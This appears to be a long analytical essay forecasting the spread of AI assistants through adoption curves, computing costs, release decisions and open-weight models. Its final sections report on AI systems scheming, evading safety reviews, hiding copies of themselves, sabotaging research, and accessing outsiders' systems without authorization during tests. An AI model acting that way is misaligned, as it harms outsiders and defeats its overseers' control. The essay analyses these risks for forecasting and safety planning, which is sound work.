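In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers hadn't yet done much for productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first electrified by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shaft and belts. They saved some money on power, but the factory worked much as it had before.

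The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of crowding them around a shaft. They could also build lighter, single-story factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

This took decades, largely because owners with sound buildings and working steam engines had little reason to scrap them until they wore out or electricity became much cheaper. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of factory. Motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened and about half by around 1920. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the following decade.

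A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that uses a large motor to turn its old shafts. To gain more, it may have to redesign its workflows. It should do this faster than a manufacturer could put up a new building, since it can try a new way of handling invoices in a week and go back if it fails. David's account therefore gives good reason to expect a delay, but only weakly suggests that it will last 20 to 40 years.

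American employment data are evidence against a sudden transformation of work, but they are consistent with either a gradual one or none. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6%, and payroll data through early 2026 show no such drop. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.2%, which is too little to detect.

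Electricity is less useful for judging how fast firms adopt AI. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of American firms that use AI with the tenth of factory power that electric motors supplied at a similar age. The power figure measures how much of the work motors did, but a firm counts as an AI user even if it used AI for only one task. The share of factories with at least one motor must have been higher than a tenth, so the comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading relative to electric motors.

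### Extending the curves

If we choose a ceiling K, two observations are enough to fix a logistic curve, because the quantity ln(Y/(K − Y)) rises in a straight line with slope r. The Census Bureau's figures for American firms were 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% about eleven months later. With a ceiling of 100%,

r = [ln(0.246/0.754) − ln(0.173/0.827)] / (11/12) ≈ 0.48 per year

The curve then needs another 1.12/0.48, or about 2.3 years, to reach half of firms, and 2.9 years more to reach 80%.

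*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the quarterly share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for work, starting at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024. The table's global figure is Microsoft's estimate that about 16% of working-age people used AI tools in the second half of 2025, up 1.2 points from the first half.

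| Who uses AI | Observations used | r per year | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.48 | Around the start of 2029 | Around the end of 2031 |
| US workers | 33.3% to 45.2%, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.29 | Early 2027 | Late 2031 |
| US workers | All eight quarters | 0.35 | Around the start of 2027 | Around the end of 2030 |
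| US workers | 31.0% to 45.2%, fourth quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.40 | Late 2026 | Spring 2030 |
| Working-age people worldwide | First to second half of 2025 | 0.18 | Late 2034 | About 2042 |

The dates for 50% are more reliable than the dates for 80%, especially for workers, who are already nearly at half. Workers' use dipped to 31.0% in late 2024, and starting the calculation from that quarter instead of the one before makes their 80% date more than a year and a half earlier. The 80% date for firms is just as sensitive, and could fall anywhere from early 2031 to late 2032 if each of the firm figures is wrong by half a percentage point.

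Earlier data give some independent support for the firms' growth rate. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, when the Census Bureau still asked its narrower question. If the share was about 10% that September, r was about 0.56, not far from the more recent 0.48.

Another survey gives a much slower rate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey's survey of organizations and got a growth rate (r) of 0.25, though the fit was poor. At that rate, adoption among American firms would reach 50% in 2031 and 80% in late 2036. For AI agents, the paper instead chose 0.85, which would bring adoption to 80% by late 2029, seven years earlier.

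**A lower ceiling.** Some people and firms may never use AI, so adoption may level off below 100%. If the ceiling for workers is 70%, a curve through their first and last figures still reaches half in early 2027, a month or two later than before, but never reaches 80%. For firms, a plausible ceiling is 62%, the share of British businesses that don't consider AI irrelevant to them. American firms would then reach half around the end of 2029, about a year later than without a ceiling. The delay grows as the ceiling gets closer to half, and with a ceiling of 45%, firms would never reach it.

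Growth so far can't show which ceiling is right, and survey results conflict on whether use at work is still growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that surveys by Gallup and by Bick, Blandin and Deming report continued increases, while one by Hartley and colleagues reports a decline.

The share of American adults who use AI almost daily rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% has an r of 2.4, five times the rate for firms. On that curve, half of adults would use AI almost daily by the spring of 2027, and 80% by that autumn. But a curve with a ceiling of 25% fits the same two points and is almost flat by early 2027. Two points five months apart aren't enough to tell whether near-daily use will level off at a quarter of adults or reach nearly all of them.

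*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early data on home solar panels to predict adoption in later quarters. The predictions missed by 47% on average because adoption had not yet taken on the S-shape the model assumes. A model of how households weigh costs and benefits missed by 16%. That approach is harder to apply to AI assistants because few people know what one will be worth to them in 2030.

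### Is AI really like these technologies?

The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster is that it runs on devices people already own. Homes needed wiring before they could use electricity, and someone who wanted a computer in 1981 had to buy one and learn to use it. Appel and colleagues attribute much of AI's rapid spread to existing digital infrastructure and to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without training. These advantages probably explain much of why AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. They should also help agents spread, since people can set up an agent on a phone they already have.

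The advantage applies only to people who are online, and about a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025. If that limits AI use to 75% of working-age people, the world curve reaches half around the end of 2035 instead of late 2034. The limit should rise as more people get online, so the delay will probably be shorter.

Easy access also makes the adoption figures less impressive, because people can try a chatbot for free. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 62% of Americans had adopted generative AI by May 2026, but only a quarter of users used it daily.

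The comparison with computers could reverse if we count only daily users. In 1984, seven years after the first mass-market machines, 25% of American workers used a computer at work. If just over half of them used it every day, that was about 13% of workers, the same share that Gallup found using AI daily in early 2026. The Census figures don't show how often people used their computers, but companies that had paid for expensive machines presumably wanted them used.

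The remaining difficulty is that a fixed curve assumes people are adopting the same thing throughout, but AI keeps changing. Hybrid corn also changed as it spread. In *Introduction to R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) recalled that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which adoption depended only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he tried making adoption depend on profitability, which rose as the seed improved and its price fell.

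Improvements in AI can raise the ceiling on adoption as well as its speed. A lawyer who has no use for a chatbot may want an agent that can assemble a case file. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve will therefore underestimate how far AI spreads, and replaces it with three overlapping curves, one for each wave of capability. This is a sensible way to describe the past, since electricity and computing also came in waves, but it is less helpful for forecasting because nobody can measure the ceiling of a wave that has barely begun.

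Personal agents are at that stage. Probably no more than 5% of American adults, and perhaps only 1%, had a working agent by the end of October 2026. The table shows when half would have one if agents spread at one of the growth rates above and adoption didn't level off before reaching 100%.

| Growth rate | Half of US adults, starting from 5% | Half of US adults, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29, as for workers' use of AI | Early 2037 | Late 2042 |
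| 0.48, as for firms' use of AI | Late 2032 | Spring 2036 |
| 0.85, the rate assumed for AI agents | Spring 2030 | Early 2032 |

This range includes four, ten and sixteen years. The starting share matters almost as much as the growth rate, so a good survey of how many people have a working agent would improve the forecast more than a better formula. These dates are for any connected agent, not only powerful ones, in one rich country. Powerful agents will take longer to reach most of the world's adults, unless better models make them spread considerably faster than chatbots did.

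## Whether computing costs and release decisions will keep strong assistants from the public

Computing costs could delay powerful assistants for most people by a few years, but probably not by ten. Developers' decisions to hold back their strongest models should delay such assistants even less, because an assistant can be powerful without the strongest model. Those decisions have a much larger effect on how far most people's assistants will lag behind the strongest AI.

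### How fast the price is falling

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year. Prices within each tier of models fell more slowly, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

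The figures for each tier understate how fast an assistant gets cheaper, since an economy model today can do far more than one could three years ago. The bar for "powerful" is fixed, so the relevant price is the price of reaching it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

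An earlier Epoch AI study found much faster falls, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the benchmark. Epoch AI no longer considers it ideal evidence, partly because it didn't account for the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce. Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost developers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. That is only about 1.6 times a year, but the forecast assumes a fixed model size, so it leaves out savings from smaller models that do the same work. For hardware alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year.

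| Source | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | What $100 becomes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A fixed level of capability | 5 to 10 times | 10 to 80 cents |
| Du | A token from an economy model | 1.9 times | $15 |
| Du | A token from a mid-tier model | 1.6 times | $26 |
| Gartner | Running a trillion-parameter model | At least 1.6 times | $25 or less |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Computing power from AI chips | 1.5 times | $30 |

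This forecast should use the first row, but that row may be too optimistic about assistants. Epoch AI notes that models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A brittle model would make a poor assistant, so the cost of a good one might fall only by a factor of two or three a year.

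### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

At each step of an agent's loop, the model reads the record of everything so far. If every step adds k tokens to the record, n steps require the model to read

k · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Fifty steps of 2,000 tokens each produce a record of only 100,000 tokens, but the model reads about 2.55 million along the way.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on coding tasks used, on average, 1,200 times as many tokens as chats about code, and that most of the cost came from what the model read. Using more tokens did not make the agents more likely to succeed.

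These numbers overstate the bill because developers store the model's work on the earlier part of the record. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth of the normal price for rereading that part. In the fifty-step example, this lowers the cost to that of about 345,000 fresh tokens.

Better design can cut the computing cost further. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a robot agent running on GPT-6 Astra used 1.09 million tokens to put a can of soup in a basket when it requested each action separately, but 219,000 when it wrote code that combined several actions. On a simpler task, turning on a kettle, combining actions in code reduced token use only 1.2-fold.

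Each personal agent needs its own cloud computer, a cost that chatbots don't have. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, describing Dots as "on the compute heavy side". Grok Bot, a rival agent launched in August, had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*), but Elon Musk said that serving them cost too much relative to revenue. He was answering a customer who had hit the weekly limit sooner than usual, and he appears to have tightened that limit to save money (Wright, 2026, *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok*).

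### Dots, from $100 to $20 a month

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, for its Pro and Business Premium plans. The cheapest Pro plan cost $100 a month and included one dot. OpenAI planned to sell extra dots later but had not announced the price. Dots was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch, possibly because of their privacy laws, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

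In early November OpenAI began sending some of the dots' tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it said cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. On December 2, citing its models' improved efficiency, it opened Dots to Europe and to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), one-fifth of the entry price nine weeks earlier.

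The sevenfold saving is a poor basis for extrapolation. It comes from OpenAI's own test, *LifeVal*, which covers jobs such as finding childcare and filling in government paperwork. A Korean summary, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), points out that outsiders can't reproduce the scores because OpenAI has not published the full set of 169 tasks or the grading method. It also reports that the older GPT-5.6 cost about half as much as GPT-6 Astra and scored nearly the same, 80.0% against 80.6%. Measured from GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-6 Astra, the saving is closer to three and a half times.

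The price of a subscription is also a poor guide to the cost of running an agent all day. OpenAI can charge $20 because most subscribers will use their dots lightly.

### The chips needed for a billion agents

How much computing power would it take for one billion people to run an agent all day? The number of chips is

chips = users × tokens per user per day / tokens per chip per day

No developer publishes all of these quantities, so the estimate below relies on rough assumptions.

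**A busy user might need about 10 million tokens a day.** *El Agente Quntur* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 110.4 million tokens on 17 quantum chemistry tasks, or 6.5 million per task. If nine-tenths of those were reread tokens, which cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, each task used the equivalent of about 1.2 million fresh tokens. The daily estimate assumes eight such tasks. A specialized agent did the same chemistry with about a quarter of the tokens.

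AI hardware is usually counted in H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so if it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the chip's theoretical limit is 5,000 tokens a second. Chips are idle much of the time, either while data loads or because there are too few requests, so this estimate assumes a fifth of that limit, which is 1,000 tokens a second, or 86 million a day.

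Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock grows at the same pace, it will reach the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

These figures imply that one chip can support between eight and nine people, so a billion people would need about 116 million chips. That is 2.9 times as many as the world has. It is also 68 times the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, by another Epoch AI estimate, to serve around a billion users and do its research.

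The table shows how many chips are needed if the first two assumptions are off by a factor of ten.

| Tokens per user per day | 10,000 tokens per second per chip | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 million chips | 12 million | 116 million |
| 10 million | 12 million | 116 million | 1.2 billion |
| 100 million | 116 million | 1.2 billion | 12 billion |

A tenfold error in the number of installed chips would change the result just as much. If there are 400 million, a billion agents would need 29% of them, and if there are 4 million, the agents would need 29 times as many as exist. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the chips needed runs from about 5% of those installed to about 160 times as many. The estimate alone is therefore too uncertain to show whether enough chips are installed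 today to run a billion agents all day.

A rough calculation helps in judging how long a shortage could last. If a fifth of the world's AI chips were available for personal agents, they could support about 70 million people at the end of 2026. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and agents get no more efficient, that share could support a billion people in late 2029 and three billion, about half the world's adults, in early 2031. If the 70 million estimate is off by a factor of ten, these dates move by only about two and a half years.

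The most worrying assumption is the growth rate. If the stock of chips grew only 1.5-fold a year, there would not be enough for a billion agents until about mid-2033, and a tenfold error in the wrong direction would delay that to 2039. Electricity is one reason growth might slow. The 15 million H100-equivalents in an earlier count needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, 116 million would need about 77 gigawatts, or about 130 at the rate of OpenAI's own fleet, although newer chips do more computing per watt. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, but local opposition in the United States is strong enough that OpenAI has started calling its data centers "compute campuses".

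But most people would not keep an agent busy all day. One demanding task a day takes about an eighth of the tokens, so a billion people would need about 14 million chips, roughly a third of those installed. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, one such task a day costs about $21 a month in chip rental, and an all-day agent costs about $170. The cost of the all-day agent would fall to $20 a month in about 16 months if costs dropped fivefold a year, or in a little over five years if only the hardware improved.

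Even $20 a month is too much for most of the world. It is a tenth of the income of someone who earns $200 a month, so powerful assistants will probably have to be free or nearly free in poorer countries. If computing prices fall fivefold each year, $20 of computing will cost 80 cents in two years, which advertising or commissions on purchases might cover. If prices only halve each year, it will cost $5, which is harder to give away. The third premise of the ten-year argument, that there will be enough computing power at low enough prices, therefore looks likely to hold for one demanding task a day but is less certain for agents that run continuously.

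### Models that developers hold back

Developers restrict their models in several ways, and most of the restrictions so far would hardly affect someone who wants help with their mail.

The mildest restriction is a staged release. In September, OpenAI first offered a limited group of business customers, including some in a cybersecurity program, the version of GPT-6 Astra that can operate a computer. It said paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days (Fortune (2026)).

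Anthropic restricts some uses of its model instead of delaying the release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable may refuse some of a security engineer's legitimate work, but an accountant would probably never notice the difference. For most purposes, then, the public has Anthropic's best released model.

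Delaying a model's release affects all its potential users. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, the day before it launched Dots. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorized actions. Persistence is a particular problem in an assistant, because the same trait that helps it get a refund from a reluctant shop could also lead it to use an account without permission. Still, OpenAI began selling the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

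Future delays could be longer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have reportedly been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models, the most capable in existence, for internal use only.

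The companies' responses left their plans open. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that a model kept inside the company can still do damage. Earlier in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company would soon release one of its strongest internal models, the one that can solve the hardest mathematical problems, according to 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准* (2026). Employees' doubts are good evidence that the companies might withhold models, but they don't establish what the companies will do. Both companies also have a reason to release models, because they need revenue to pay for their chips.

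### A proposed limit on the frontier

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

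Agreed limits need a common measure, and the one they suggest is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so the limit would be a minimum that no company's model could go below without approved safeguards.

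Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model a better agent without making it better at predicting text.

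Kaplan's last objection suggests that assistants might keep improving under such a limit. They could also get more expensive to run, since Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. The proposal concerns AI that exceeds human ability, and a powerful assistant can be much less capable than that. Like a pause in training, a limit would probably do little to slow the spread of such assistants.

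### Open-weight models

One company's decision to withhold a model matters less if another company gives away one nearly as good. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Researchers have measured how far they trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

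| Source | Date | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

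Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects most of these results, and the British one comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag may be longer in practice, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

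A four-month lag also understates how far behind open models are. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, and open models may need more than four months to reach the best closed model's current score. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to close. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

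The strongest open-weight models are also too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people could use it only through a company that runs it for them.

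Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on one graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can run a model about as capable as the best of late 2025, without a subscription and without any company being able to switch it off. They would still have to set it up as an agent, and a single card that other programs also need is poorly suited to running an assistant around the clock.

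American chip rules could widen the gap. Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

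Doubling the time between releases increases the average lag behind the frontier, because an open-weight model falls further behind every month until its successor appears. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is one month behind on release, the average lag is four months. With a release every 12 months, the average rises to seven, even if each new model is still only one month behind on release. With fewer chips, new models would probably start further behind than that. Other developers may fill some of the gap, but many of them are Chinese and face the same rule.

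### Two separate forecasts

These lags are all short compared with ten years. If an open-weight model becomes good enough to serve as a powerful assistant a year after the best closed model does, people could still get one even if American developers withheld everything they built from then on. Release decisions are therefore fairly unlikely to undermine the fourth premise of the ten-year argument, unless governments restrict open-weight models or chips become too scarce to run them.

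A powerful assistant may not be near the frontier, meaning within a year of the strongest model in existence, released or not. If time horizons double every four months, the earlier pace METR measured, a model that is one year behind can handle tasks only an eighth as long. Someone could have an assistant that does a full day of professional work while a developer's internal model does a week and a half.

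Computing costs are another reason the two forecasts differ. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some top AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, nearly 35,000 times the daily price of a $20 monthly subscription. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, $20 a month will buy the same work in four and a half to six and a half years. By then the researchers will presumably be buying something better, and Gartner also doubts that cheaper tokens will make frontier AI widely available.

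So the forecast for powerful assistants already differs from the forecast for assistants near the frontier. If companies never released another frontier model, most people could still plausibly have a powerful assistant by the late 2030s, but they would never have one near the frontier. An agreed limit of the kind Altman and Brockman propose could bring the two forecasts back together. If it stopped the frontier from advancing for several years, prices would keep falling and open-weight developers would keep catching up, so the assistant on an ordinary phone might end up closer to the best existing AI than it is today.

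## Whether dangerous AI could arrive before assistants are widespread

Scott Alexander's odds imply about a two-in-three chance that AI will outdo the top human geniuses before it does half of all knowledge work. But they imply only a one-in-three chance that AI will outdo those geniuses by 2036, when most people will be using a powerful assistant according to the ten-year estimate. Dangerous AI could therefore arrive before or after assistants are widespread, so safety researchers have to plan for two separate deadlines.

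AI safety research has two deadlines. The first is the date when some AI system, anywhere, becomes able to cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. By then, researchers need to be able to detect a model that deceives its developer. The second is the date when most people and firms depend on assistants, which is roughly when researchers need a way to stop one fraudulent email from fooling millions of agents.

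Most people could come to depend on assistants too weak to cause a catastrophe years before anyone builds a system that could. But if the dangerous system and the popular assistant were the same model, the danger would always come first, because a developer has to build a model before anyone else can use it.

### The superhuman gap

Alexander's superhuman gap starts at AGI, which he defines as AI able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs. It ends when AI clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. Different systems could lead in different fields, with one surpassing Einstein at physics and another surpassing Mozart at music. On Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that this gap is under 1 year, 50% that it is under 4 and 75% that it is under 10. For his diffusion gap, he gives a 25% chance that it is under 3 years and 50% that it is under 10.

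He expects a short superhuman gap because AI went from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many domains, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Board games are the usual precedent. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in only a year. Chess took longer, with nine years between a computer's first tournament win against a grandmaster, in 1988, and the first match win against the world champion.

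Games may also be a misleading guide, because the rules determine who won and a program can practice against itself millions of times. Nobody can score a legal strategy that way, and in METR's November results, models still did badly at work that requires judgment. Alexander himself expects progress to be harder beyond the human range, where there is less training data. His estimate of a one-in-four chance of a gap longer than ten years looks reasonable.

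Both gaps start at AGI, so they run at the same time. Alexander concludes from the medians, 4 years against 10, that superhuman AI comes first in most of the futures he foresees. The medians alone can't prove that, but his full odds allow a rough calculation. The table assumes that the gaps are independent and that every length within a range is equally likely. He gives no odds for which gap is shorter when both exceed ten years, so the table splits those cases evenly.

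| Superhuman gap | Chance of this | Chance that the diffusion gap is longer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 96% | 24% |
| 1 to 4 years | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 to 10 years | 25% | 61% | 15% |
| Over 10 years | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Total | | | 65% |

For example, suppose the superhuman gap is between 1 and 4 years. There is a 50% chance that the diffusion gap is more than 10 years, in which case it is certain to be longer than the superhuman gap. There is a 25% chance that it is between 3 and 10 years, in which case it has a 98% chance of being longer. There is a 25% chance that it is under 3 years, in which case it has a 22% chance of being longer. The overall chance that the diffusion gap is longer is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.22, or 80%.

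The total would be 59% if diffusion always came first when both gaps exceed ten years, and 72% if it never did.

The two gaps are probably not independent, because they share causes. A better training method would probably shorten both, and a shortage of chips could lengthen both. If the gaps always fell at the same percentile of their distributions, superhuman AI would come first at every percentile for which Alexander gives both figures, and the estimate would be close to 100%. But a developer that moves chips from serving customers to research may shorten the superhuman gap and lengthen the diffusion gap. If the gaps always fell at opposite percentiles, the estimate would be 62%. Allowing for dependence is therefore more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it much.

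Superhuman AI could also speed up the spread of assistants by helping companies install them. Superhuman AI would still have come first, but the time between its arrival and widespread use of assistants would be shorter.

The larger problem is that a model far better than people at hacking or biology might be able to cause a catastrophe even if it were mediocre in most other fields. In that case, the first deadline would come well before the superhuman gap ended, and perhaps before AGI.

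### Internal deployment

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* why this could make the first deadline arrive early. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the company has a strong reason to use its best model to build the next one. If the next model is a better researcher, it takes over the work, and the cycle repeats without any customer involvement.

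Their example starts from an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. They suppose that an AI researcher raises this to ninefold. The time t needed for a year's worth of ordinary progress then satisfies

9^t = 3

which gives t = 0.5, or six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is really a doubling, because the gains compound. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold saving each year, and a year's progress in four months.

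The calculation also assumes a constant speed-up, but in a feedback loop each new model would increase it. Nobody knows how strong that loop would be. Alexander considers self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast, because it could stall for lack of chips or accelerate enormously.

Internal models may also run with fewer restrictions than public ones. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply even with harmful requests. A research agent might need access to the company's code and chips, and perhaps to the training of its own successor. Developers also have less commercial reason to make an internal model safe, because no customer will leave if it misbehaves. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculation, since companies publish little about internal use. Regulators also see little of it. Most legal duties apply only once a company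 releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end in catastrophe. In the first, the model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its task is to improve AI research, and safety reviews slow the work down. Each time it gets around a review, its results improve and training reinforces the behavior. Eventually it might hide copies of itself or sabotage research that could expose it. In the second, the model obeys a few executives, who use it to gain political power with far fewer accomplices than a coup normally needs. If progress came from better software alone, there would be no new data center to alert outsiders.

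Both scenarios are hypothetical, but models under test have already harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the evaluation and left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an agent OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, and that OpenAI said in August it would slow its model development.

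None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but they show that a model with no customers can harm outsiders if it has an internet connection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through internal use, at least for misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in some contexts.

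### How dangerous are present models?

In its report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in February. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked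 only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more here than their conclusion. If a model is safe because it is weak, its successors may not be safe, whereas good alignment training might carry over to them. Time horizons have been doubling every few months, so a low risk rating for the models of July 2026 is weak evidence that models will be safe in 2028, and even weaker evidence for 2036.

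METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a September evaluation, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

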